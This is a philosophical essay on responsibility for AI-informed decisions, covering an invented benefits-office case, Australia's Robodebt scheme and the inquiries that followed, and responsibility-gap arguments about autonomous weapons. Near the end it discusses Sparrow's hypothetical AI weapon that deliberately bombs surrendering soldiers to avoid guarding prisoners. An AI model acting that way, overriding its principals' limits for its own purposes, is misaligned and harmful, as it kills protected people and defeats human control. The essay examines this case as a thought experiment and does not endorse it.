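# Who is responsible for decisions informed by AI: AI as tool, as agent and as source of belief

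## What it means to be responsible for a decision, and three accounts of AI's part in it

Public officials, judges and military commanders now base some of their decisions on the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as a risk score, a summary of evidence, or a recommendation to pay or refuse a claim. Some of that output is wrong, and people are harmed as a result. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who is responsible for these decisions. Part of the disagreement is verbal, since "responsible" has several meanings. The rest is about what the AI system contributed, and whether to think of it as a tool, an agent or a source of belief.

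In an invented case, Joan Harker decides claims in a benefits office. The office (the deployer) has bought an AI system from a software company (the developer). The system compares each claim with payroll records and displays a recommendation. For a claim from Petrie, who has just lost his job, it displays "refuse: undeclared earnings". The earnings belong to another man with the same name. The claim file contains a letter from Petrie's former employer that would have exposed the mistake. Harker refuses the claim without opening the letter, and Petrie falls behind with his rent and loses his flat.

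### Four senses of "responsible"

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it played a part in the events that led to it. Harker, the AI system and the payroll database are all responsible in this sense, but that alone doesn't make any of them blameworthy. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist holding a tube of poison. If a fly in her eye makes her stumble and the tube breaks, she has caused her colleagues' deaths, but she is to blame for them only if she drops it on purpose.

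Operational responsibility is the assigned duty to run, check or stop a process. If Harker's job description includes verifying every refusal, she has that duty regardless of who is later to blame. The 2025 chapter uses a slightly wider notion, role responsibility, which also covers parents and teachers. It holds that anyone who fails in such a duty is at least a candidate for blame. That seems too hasty when an employer assigns the duty but withholds the means to perform it, as when an official has to decide ninety claims in a day and cannot read all the files.

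Someone is liable when the law can make them pay or punish them, even if they are not morally at fault. German law makes the keeper of a car pay for damage the car causes in traffic even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A court might likewise order the benefits office to compensate Petrie without finding that anyone there behaved badly.

Someone is morally responsible for an act if it is fitting to praise them, blame them or demand that they justify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, much of the modern literature starts from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which treats blame as a response to the ill will or indifference that someone's conduct reveals. Later philosophers have distinguished excuses from exemptions. An excuse (it was an accident, she had no way of knowing) clears a person of blame for one act but leaves her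 open to blame for others. An exemption applies to someone who is not a fitting target of blame for anything, such as a small child. If Harker is blameless, she has an excuse, whereas if blame does not suit the AI system, it is because the system is exempt.

A person can be answerable for a decision without deserving blame for it. She is answerable if others can properly ask her to justify the decision. This may be the more basic idea, since *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (2020) gives "to be answerable for something" as the minimal meaning of responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) draws attention to the person whom the decision affects and who may ask "Why?" Petrie may ask Harker this. If she can reply only that the system recommended refusal, she has told him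 nothing about his claim, which is a failing even if everyone agrees that she does not deserve blame.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, besides having caused the outcome. The control condition requires that the person could have influenced what happened. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might follow. Both go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where an act is voluntary if it originates in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances.

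Aristotle defines compulsion narrowly. A man carried off by the wind is compelled because he contributes nothing to what happens. A sailor who throws cargo overboard in a storm does contribute, and Aristotle counts his act as closer to voluntary, even though nobody would do it in ordinary circumstances. Harker resembles the sailor because she still chooses under the pressure of her daily quota, though that pressure may be grounds for some pardon.

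Aristotle excuses ignorance only when it concerns particulars, such as whom one is acting on or with what instrument; not knowing right from wrong is no excuse. One of his examples is a man who thinks a sharp spear has a protective button on its point. Coeckelbergh observes that later philosophers often ignored the instrument, and argues that it matters again with AI because someone who decides with a system whose workings she cannot see does not sufficiently know what she is deciding with.

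The modern form of the control condition owes most to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They start from a type of example that Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969, which can be adapted to the benefits office. Suppose the software would have blocked any attempt by Harker to approve the claim. She never tries to approve it; she looks at the screen, thinks "another cheat" and refuses. She could not have changed the result, yet she still seems responsible for refusing. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. They argue that it requires "guidance control", which means that the action must come from the agent's own psychological mechanism and that this mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. An agent with such a mechanism may miss some good reasons, but the reasons she does recognize, including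 moral ones, form an intelligible pattern.

If Harker would have approved the claim with the employer's letter open in front of her, her way of deciding was responsive to reasons. But if she has developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it warrants, and now clicks "accept" whatever the file contains, she may lack guidance control when she clicks. Someone may still be to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver with epilepsy who knows that she may have a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during one. She could not control the car, but she is responsible for the injury because she knowingly took the risk. The same reasoning applies to Harker if she noticed the habit forming, and to a manager who saw that staff had stopped opening files.

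*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides the knowledge condition into four kinds of awareness: of the action, of its moral significance, of its consequences and, more controversially, of alternatives to it. Harker knew that she was refusing a claim, but she did not know that the man was entitled to the money, and blame depends on this second kind of knowledge. Philosophers also dispute how exactly a person must foresee the consequences. Some require a belief that this specific kind of event might happen, while others require only a belief that someone might be harmed. The dispute matters a great deal for software, because no engineer at the developer foresaw Petrie's eviction, but an engineer who matched records by name could easily foresee that people with common names would suffer for it.

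Most philosophers, including Fischer and Ravizza, treat control and knowledge as separate conditions for responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, a minority regard knowledge as part of control, because they think a person cannot control what she is unaware of.

### Ignorance that does not excuse

Ignorance is a poor defence when a person had a duty to find out, and such ignorance is called culpable. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, since the offender had the power not to get drunk, and he extends the point to ignorance through carelessness. Holly Smith (1983) introduced the term "benighting act" for the earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant. Harker's benighting act was leaving the letter unopened, and the engineer's may have been failing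 to run a test.

Michael Zimmerman (1997) used this idea in an argument that could excuse nearly everyone. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is blameworthy only if she is blameworthy for the ignorance. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so she is blameworthy for her ignorance only if she is blameworthy for an earlier act that caused it. But she is blameworthy for that act only if she knew at the time that it was wrong and might leave her ignorant. If she did not know, she must be blameworthy for a still earlier act, and so on. She is therefore blameworthy only if the chain leads back to an act she knew was wrong, and such acts may be rare.

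Critics reply that the argument requires too much awareness for blame. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds it the wrong food was not consciously thinking of the allergy, but most people still blame her. Some critics conclude that a belief stored at the back of the mind is enough for blame, others that the capacity to become aware is. The regress also has less force in public administration than in private life. A manual usually sets out the duty to check, and staff hear of it in training, so at some point someone probably neglected it knowingly. The argument is stronger for duties that nobody wrote down, which may be most of the duties involved in using new software.

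Some ignorance cannot be cured by taking more care. Suppose Harker does open the letter and thinks the claim sound, but the screen still reads "refuse". Either the system has matched the wrong man or it has picked up earnings that the letter leaves out. If the screen gives no grounds and she cannot look at the payroll record, she cannot tell which, and either decision is close to a guess. Since her ignorance doesn't come from carelessness, the question of responsibility shifts to whoever bought a system that gave her nothing to check.

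### Many hands, and the institution as a whole

Several people contributed to Petrie's refusal: an engineer who matched records by name, an official who bought the system, a director who set the quota, and Harker. Philosophers speak of the problem of many hands when many people each contributed a little and it is hard to find a responsible individual. The 2025 chapter illustrates it with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that might have given a warning. On the chapter's analysis, several people were responsible for the disaster, but it is hard to find out who was responsible for what, and how far. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions.

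The problem of many hands is harder to distinguish from a responsibility gap than the ferry case suggests. If each of Petrie's four contributors lacked, through no fault of their own, a piece of knowledge that one of the others had, a better investigation would not find a culprit. AI makes this situation more likely. Coeckelbergh points out that software passes between organisations over many years, that people may use it for purposes far from the original one, and that a fault may arise between components, as when a defective sensor sends wrong data to a program that works correctly. He speaks of "many things" alongside many hands. He adds that the parties often have an interest in misdescribing their own share.

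One response is to hold the institution itself responsible, in addition to its members. Peter French argued in the 1980s that a corporation can be a moral person because it has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and rules that determine whose decisions count as the corporation's. This structure lets it form intentions and act on them. In *Responsibility Incorporated*, Philip Pettit gives three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible: it faces significant choices, can recognise the relative value of the options, and can choose in the light of those values. He argues that organised groups routinely meet all three.

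Pettit and Christian List, who developed the theory of group agents together, argue that a group is more than the sum of its members. They rely on cases in which a group's view departs from its members' views. Suppose a three-person board must decide whether officials may refuse claims without a second check. The rules permit this only if the system is accurate enough and mistakes are easy to reverse.

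| | Accurate enough? | Mistakes easy to reverse? | Allow refusals without a second check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board that votes on the two grounds and follows the result will allow unchecked refusals, though two of its three members think it should not. B and C can truthfully say they were against it. Pettit has this sort of case in mind when he argues that holding the institution responsible is not redundant, because its members may have excuses that it lacks.

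The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* divides sceptics into two groups. Methodological individualists deny that a group, as distinct from its members, can be a moral agent. Normative individualists think collective blame is unfair because it falls on people who did nothing wrong. Some sceptics add that a group has no control of its own, because it can act only through its members. Coeckelbergh similarly writes that an organisation's responsibility remains traceable to human beings. In the board's case, a sceptic can say that B and C are responsible for accepting the voting rule. This is fair for a board of three that wrote its own rules, but much less convincing for an old ministry whose procedures were chosen by nobody who now works there. An early objection to French was that his sense of "intend" was so undemanding that plants and chess computers would have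 intentions too. French is unlikely to have welcomed that consequence, but others have since taken it seriously.

### The tool, agency and epistemic accounts

On the tool account, an AI system is an instrument, and responsibility lies with the people who make and use it. Coeckelbergh allows AI a kind of agency but still reserves responsibility for humans, because AI lacks freedom and awareness. He says he is assuming this, not arguing for it. For public offices, *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) concludes that every outcome must trace back to human moral agents, who need both real discretion and an aversion to punishment. Someone who can be punished but has no discretion is a "moral crumple zone". Harker is close to being one if her quota leaves her no time for the files.

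On the agency account, some AI systems act in their own right, so it is an open question whether they can bear responsibility. Harker's system, which puts a line of text on a screen, is a weak candidate. A system that stopped payments and handled appeals by itself would be a stronger one. The answer depends on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, separate theorists who think that certain capacities make someone responsible, whatever others feel, from theorists who think that the practice of holding people responsible comes first. If capacities come first, we can ask whether a machine meets Pettit's three conditions, and List has extended the theory of group agents to AI in this way. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also requires a capacity to be affected, bodily or mentally, by other people's reactions, since blame is pointless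 without it. The chapter finds no such capacity in present machines but does not rule it out for future ones. But a benefits office does not feel anything either, so this test may rule out institutions as well as machines.

On the epistemic account, responsibility depends on who was entitled to rely on an output and who had a duty to check it. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), which deals with language models in democratic debate, distinguishes a tool from an "epistemic agent" by whether people treat the output as an input to their own deliberation or as a position already reasoned through. By that test, Harker's system was more than a tool on the day she refused Petrie, whatever the purchase contract called it. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), an analysis of the language of higher-education research on generative AI, gives further reason to distrust the label. It found that passages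 presenting AI as a "tool" contained more phrases in which the AI does something than passages using any of the other three descriptions it compared. Harker's own responsibility depends on what the office had told her. If it had tested the system on namesakes and assured staff that the problem was solved, she had some right to rely on it, and the failure lies with the testing.

The three accounts address partly different questions. The tool account concerns what kind of thing can bear responsibility. It limits responsibility to people and institutions, but does not settle whether it lies with Harker, her director or the engineer. The epistemic account helps to settle that, so the two are compatible. The epistemic account is also compatible with the agency account, because even if the bad advice had come from a human colleague, who is clearly an agent, one would still ask whether Harker should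 have checked it. Only the tool and agency accounts conflict directly, over whether the system itself could ever bear any responsibility.

Whichever account one favours, three questions help with an actual case. The first is who could have changed the outcome. Frankfurt's example makes this an imperfect test of blame, but the question still brings out facts that matter, such as whether the software let Harker override it. Harker could have opened the letter, the director could have lowered the quota, and the engineer could have matched records by tax number. The second question is who knew, or should have known, what could go wrong. The engineer should have known that people can share a name, and so should the office if earlier claimants had complained. The third is who can be made to answer for the decision. Petrie can appeal to the office and demand reasons from Harker, but he has no dealings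 with the developer and may never learn its name.

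## Robodebt: an automated welfare scheme and the view of AI as a tool

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of people that it had paid them too much in welfare benefits, and demanded the money back. Many of them owed nothing. Journalists called the scheme Robodebt because software compared the records and calculated the debts. The software applied fixed arithmetic that officials had chosen and did not use AI, though people often cite the scheme as a warning about AI. Robodebt is therefore the clearest test of the tool account, but also the easiest, because if people are ever entirely responsible for an automated decision, they should be when the machine only does arithmetic.

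### How averaging created false debts

Australian unemployment benefit depends on a person's earnings in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported yearly figures to the tax office. From 2004 the department routinely compared the two and found roughly 300,000 mismatches a year, but its staff could investigate only about 20,000. They seldom averaged a person's yearly income across fortnights. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the earnings were regular.

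Robodebt made averaging routine. The department started a manual version in July 2015 and an online version a year later. It wrote to people whose reported income did not match the tax office's figure, sometimes about jobs they had held as long ago as 2010, and asked them to confirm or correct the record. If someone did not reply, or no longer had the payslips, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period, worked out the benefit due on those earnings, and treated the difference as a debt. It did this whether the person had something to hide or had moved house and never seen the letter. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of people did not respond, far more than was assumed in the budget plan.

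Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits. While on benefits, she truthfully reports earning nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | On benefits (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
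| What she reported to the department | Nothing, as she was not claiming | A$0 |
| What the software assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | None | A$1,000 |

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Assumed earnings of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, so the department would calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and demand A$5,850. The software also assumed too little income for the half-year when she worked, but this doesn't reduce the debt, because she received no benefit then.

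Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay is steady. Peter Whiteford, a social security expert at the Australian National University, told the ANU Reporter that researchers had long known that many people on benefits do not have stable earnings throughout the year. In 2014, before Cabinet saw the proposal, the department compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had calculated by hand and found that just over 95 per cent differed.

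The government considered using AI for the scheme. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, it consulted Data61, part of the national science agency, which warned that the data might not be good enough. The department then settled for coded rules, which would stay the same unless a person changed them. Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, concluded in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023) that automation magnifies the effect of human decisions, "but they remain human decisions".

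### Money, settlements and deaths

Jones writes in *Fearful and forceless* that 433,000 people received unlawful debts totalling A$1.73 billion. Not all of them paid, but The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the Attorney-General's Department puts the actual savings at A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million, a net loss of about A$565 million.

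In November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government accepted orders that the debt was unlawful. It stopped relying on averaging alone that month and closed the scheme in June 2020. It then settled a class action. The settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021, totalled about A$1.87 billion, including A$751 million in repayments and the cancellation of outstanding debts. Lawyers for the class later returned to court with evidence that had emerged since, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

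Some people had died by then. The mothers of two young men who died by suicide gave evidence to the public inquiry into the scheme. The inquiry knew of a third death and was confident that there had been others.

### Whom the inquiries blamed

The settlements dealt with liability but did not determine who was to blame. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined that question and reported in July 2023. It concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Its findings about individuals, which the Attorney-General's Department summarised, mostly concern how they dealt with doubts about the law.

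In 2014, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed a briefing stating that the plan needed a change in the law. By the time a Cabinet committee considered the plan in March, officials at Human Services had removed every explicit mention of averaging from the proposal and added an assurance that how income was assessed would not change. The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had deliberately tried to mislead Cabinet, and that Kathryn Campbell, the head of that department, knew the proposal was misleading and chose to stay silent. In its view, Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask the obvious question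 of why the legal position had changed.

Public criticism grew loud in early 2017, and the Royal Commission faulted four later ministers for their responses. It found that Christian Porter could not rationally have been satisfied that the scheme was legal and should have asked for his department's legal advice. By July 2017 Alan Tudge knew of at least two suicides that relatives connected with the scheme, but he ordered no full review. He had also used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. Michael Keenan failed to make sure that his department was acting lawfully, and Stuart Robert publicly defended the debts with statistics he knew could not be right.

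Officials and lawyers helped keep the 2014 advice hidden. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, withheld it from the Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints against the government. Her superior, Finn Pratt, assured the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful without checking. Anne Pulford, one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice, wrote new advice in 2017 that defended averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission thought she most likely knew the new advice was wrong and had given way to pressure from a colleague. Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, never advised the department to get an independent opinion. The Royal Commission inferred she knew her superiors did not want one.

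The Royal Commission judged some people who relied on bad information less harshly. Marise Payne, who was Minister for Human Services in 2015, was entitled to accept the assurance in the Cabinet proposal. The Commission was stricter with Morrison over the proposal because he had signed the earlier briefing, which contradicted it. Renée Leon, who replaced Campbell in 2017, could reasonably rely on Musolino's advice at first, but by March 2019 she had enough information to doubt it. The Commission found that she misled the Ombudsman when she told him the legal position was "not uncertain".

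The Royal Commission referred several people to other bodies. The Australian Public Service Commission finished its investigations in September 2024. These led to fines and demotions but no dismissals, and found that Leon had breached the Public Service Act 13 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. It reconsidered after more than 1,200 complaints, and in March 2026 it found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by intentionally misleading officials at Social Services in 2015 and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017.

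The anti-corruption body cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It had asked a narrower question than the Royal Commission, since a minister can fail to make an obvious inquiry without acting dishonestly or in bad faith. But the two bodies also disagreed about what some people had intended. The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not hear some of their key admissions. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that such a body can force witnesses to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against them. According to the article, the two are unlikely to suffer much beyond damage to their reputations.

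### Three arguments for the tool account

None of these findings puts blame on the software, and blaming it would be strange. The philosophers who defend the tool account think the same is true of far more sophisticated systems, but they give different reasons.

In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that computer systems belong in a moral assessment of what happened, but only as part of what people did. She thinks a computer system, unlike a rock, is not morally neutral, because it has a purpose and is set up to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. The designer builds that purpose into it, and the user adds another by putting it to work. To be a moral agent, the system would also need beliefs and desires of its own, and would have to act on an intention that it freely forms. Johnson argues that computers have no such intentions,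 even if we call their internal states mental.

The fact that Robodebt's software only did the calculations doesn't excuse the officials who specified them. By having the software average the income of people who hadn't replied, officials decided to count silence as evidence against those people.

Johnson's argument that computers are not agents depends less on where their purposes come from than on their lack of a mind and freedom. An employee's purposes at work come largely from her employer, and she is still an agent. The argument would not apply to a machine that had a mind and freedom. It may also imply that the Department of Human Services is not an agent, because the department has no mind of its own, though Pettit's theory of group agents would let us blame it.

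Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argues that machines should never be treated as responsible, whatever they turn out to be like. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) and later work, she points out that people design these systems, own them and decide what they are for. People therefore choose whether a machine can be blamed, through how they build it and how they write the rules; it is not a fact for researchers to discover. Bryson thinks assigning responsibility to machines would be a bad choice, mainly because it would relieve their makers or owners of that responsibility.

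Bryson's argument is harder to refute than Johnson's. A machine with a mind would be a counterexample to Johnson's conclusion, whereas Bryson would take the machine's mind as a reason not to have built it. But her argument is about policy. If a company built such a machine anyway, her argument would still give us grounds for holding the company responsible, though it would not show that anyone who blamed the machine had misunderstood what it is.

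In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr objects to describing software in human terms, as when people say that a chatbot "hallucinates" or call it a companion. He observes that nobody calls an industrial machine "strong", though it lifts far more than a person can. He argues that the more people humanise AI, the more easily they forget that companies with their own interests built it, and the more easily those companies can avoid responsibility. This is a claim about psychology, and it could be true even if some machines were agents. Robodebt supports it only weakly, because the press put the "robo" in the name, and the officials who avoided responsibility did so without humanising the system.

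Robodebt supports Johnson and Bryson more directly, because every finding of fault was against a person or a public body. But the Royal Commission could not have worked out which people to blame from the tool account alone. It had to find out who had read which advice, who had reason to doubt it and who had a duty to ask. These questions belong to the epistemic account, and the Commission heard from 115 witnesses over 303 hours of hearings to answer them.

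### Agency laundering

If people are always responsible for what their tools do, they have a motive to make a tool look like something else. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call one way of doing this "agency laundering". An institution hands an action to a technology or a process, then uses it to deflect demands for an account of the results. The term is modelled on money laundering because the choice is still the institution's, but its origin is harder to see. Their examples include software that rates schoolteachers. A district that dismisses a teacher because of a low score can present its decision as a measurement.

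In agency laundering, someone is responsible for a decision but conceals that responsibility, so there is no responsibility gap. Rubel and colleagues treat the concealment as a wrong separate from any harm the decision caused. The teacher has a complaint against the district even if her score was accurate, because the district has made it harder for her to ask why it dismissed her.

Robodebt fits this description only in part. In January 2017 Campbell told staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The Royal Commission found this false, but it is an odd kind of laundering, since the department could have blamed the technology and instead denied that it did anything new. Most of the concealment used ordinary office methods, none of which required automation: a reworded Cabinet proposal, legal advice that stayed in draft, and a consultants' report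 that Campbell decided the department should not receive.

The software made a difference to the people who got the letters, because in its first online version it could calculate a debt without any officer looking at the file. An officer who calculates a debt by hand can explain why the person owes the money. Someone who phoned to ask about an automated debt could reach an official, but not one who had considered their case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that departments make their rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine.

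A newer Australian system is a better example of agency laundering. Assessors visit older people who need care at home and enter their findings into a program, which determines how much support the government will pay for. *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* (UA.News, October 2026) reports that assessors cannot change the result, even when they consider it clinically unacceptable, and that the public has no meaningful explanation of how the program reaches it. The Ombudsman also found that the responsible agency had not carried out the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations on transparency. An assessor can truthfully tell a family that she cannot change the result, but on the tool account their complaint belongs with the officials who wrote the rules and decided that no assessor could override them.

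### When nobody wrote the rule

Someone at Human Services wrote the averaging rule, and anyone who read it could see what was wrong with it. If the department had instead trained a machine-learning system on past overpayment cases, the system might have come to assign large debts to people with gaps between jobs without any official choosing that rule, and perhaps without anyone being able to state it. The Cabinet proposal would have contained no mention of averaging for anyone to remove, and the lawyers would have had no formula to compare with the legislation.

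Bryson already argues in her 2010 essay that people determine a machine's behaviour directly when they write its rules, and indirectly when they specify how it learns. In the imagined case, officials would still have selected the old cases, decided what the system should predict, and decided to send demands without a check. Johnson similarly argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether people remain responsible for learning systems depends on the arrangements they make, not on how complex the technology becomes. Someone has to be responsible for deciding to use a system if nobody understands it well enough to take responsibility for what it does.

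The defenders' answer is convincing for answerability and liability. The government could have owed the same refunds, and a minister could have been called before the same inquiry, whatever kind of software had calculated the debts. Blame is more difficult because of the knowledge condition. The Robodebt officials had a specific warning, a comparison in which 95 per cent of the debts came out different. Officials using a learning system might know only that it was bound to make some mistakes. Whether the defenders' answer also covers blame depends on how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be blamed for it.

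The defenders also reply that an office can test a system without understanding its rule. In the 2014 comparison, staff calculated a sample of debts by hand and checked whether the results matched. They could have done the same with a system whose rule nobody could state. An office that skips such a test is culpable for not knowing how its system performs, because it could easily have found out.

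Some errors are too rare for any reasonable test to reveal. If the department had carefully tested a learning system and it still ruined a few people in a way nobody could have foreseen, a defender of the tool account would probably call this an accident. The state would owe compensation but nobody would deserve blame, as when a well-maintained bridge collapses. The comparison fits a welfare office less well, because the office would have known that its system would wrong somebody, and would have imposed that risk, to save money, on people who could not refuse it.

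## The autonomous weapon argument: can it happen that no one is responsible?

Some philosophers think that a machine can do serious harm for which someone should be responsible, although nobody is. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for this in 2004. In 2007, Robert Sparrow argued on similar grounds that armies should not use weapons that choose their own targets. Most of his critics reject one step in his argument, and each then has to accept an awkward consequence.

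### How makers and users lose control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) starts from the control condition. A machine's operating manual describes what it will do, so that the user can predict and control it. If a candle sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

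A learning machine can do things that no manual describes. Matthias describes the history of programming as a gradual loss of control. The programmer of a conventional program writes every instruction and can find and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, so its maker can test the network but cannot read what it has learned. A machine that uses reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, often while people are already using it, so its maker has to let it make some errors. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. At each step, the machine's behaviour depends less on its maker and more on its surroundings.

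One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. In another example, a robot pet learns to save battery power by galloping, and runs into a small child. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame people for such things when they had too little control. He also considers it unrealistic for society to stop using learning machines.

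He concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats that as a different matter. He also denies that statistics could restore control. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, he says, this does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. That is true, but candle makers cannot give such a guarantee either. Much of the later debate is about whether control over the odds of error is enough for responsibility.

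Matthias also accepts that nobody is responsible for some ordinary accidents. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, society bears the loss. The missed meeting may be the same kind of accident. To show that there is a responsibility gap, one needs an example of a harm for which it would be unacceptable for nobody to be responsible.

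### Sparrow's weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes such a harm. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI does this deliberately, not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. Perhaps it acts to avoid having to guard prisoners, or to avenge other robots that the enemy has destroyed. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

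Sparrow does not have existing "fire and forget" missiles in mind, which in his view raise no new ethical problem. His weapon has something like beliefs and desires, and revises them as it learns. His argument runs as follows:

1. It is permissible to use a kind of weapon in war only if there is someone whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for killings that an autonomous weapon chooses to carry out.
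3. The commanding officer is not responsible for them.
4. The weapon is not responsible for them.
5. There is nobody else who could be responsible.
6. It is therefore wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow leaves the fifth step unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### The programmers

Sparrow thinks the programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

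The comparison with parents understates the programmers' responsibility. Parents do not raise children to kill, and cannot test a child's behaviour in thousands of simulated battles before letting it go. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) that there are no responsibility gaps. Either a harm is blameless, in which case no blame is missing, or the designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for it. They think we should worry instead about a "control gap", where a machine controls its own behaviour less well than it must to keep the risk acceptable. A weapon that bombs prisoners to avoid having to guard them plainly has a control gap, and the people who approved it owe an explanation.

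Hindriks and Veluwenkamp therefore reject the premise about programmers, at least for weapons that are not safe enough. But someone has to decide how safe is safe enough, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp must say that nobody is to blame if a weapon that meets the standard still kills prisoners. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accepted this consequence in 2016, using the same comparison with a bridge that collapses despite proper care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this comes close to begging the question, because nobody has yet settled what proper care means for a system whose behaviour emerges from learning. Their objection is weaker when a developer hardly tested its weapon, since any reasonable standard would condemn that.

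### The commander

An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and she is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that the same would be true of an autonomous weapon if it were merely inaccurate. But he thinks the officer's orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them, so punishing her would mean punishing her for a decision the weapon made.

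Requiring a human to approve each attack would help, but Sparrow doubts that it would last. Combat is getting faster, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and an army that keeps humans in charge will be at a disadvantage against one that does not. He adds that approval may not settle who is responsible. Someone still has to answer for the information on which the human relies. A fighter pilot may decide to fire because an AI system has marked another aircraft as hostile, and officers may rely on AI in a similar way when they prepare a strike, like the one that hit a school in Minab.

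Sven Nyholm (2017) rejects the premise about commanders. He agrees that such machines are agents of a kind, but argues that they act in collaboration with the humans who direct and supervise them. Similarly, an adult who sends a child into a shop to steal, and keeps watch outside, is responsible for the theft even if the child chooses what to take. This is convincing as long as humans are actually supervising the machine. If the enemy has jammed the communications link, the officer has only given an order, some hours earlier, and more explanation is needed of why that order makes her responsible.

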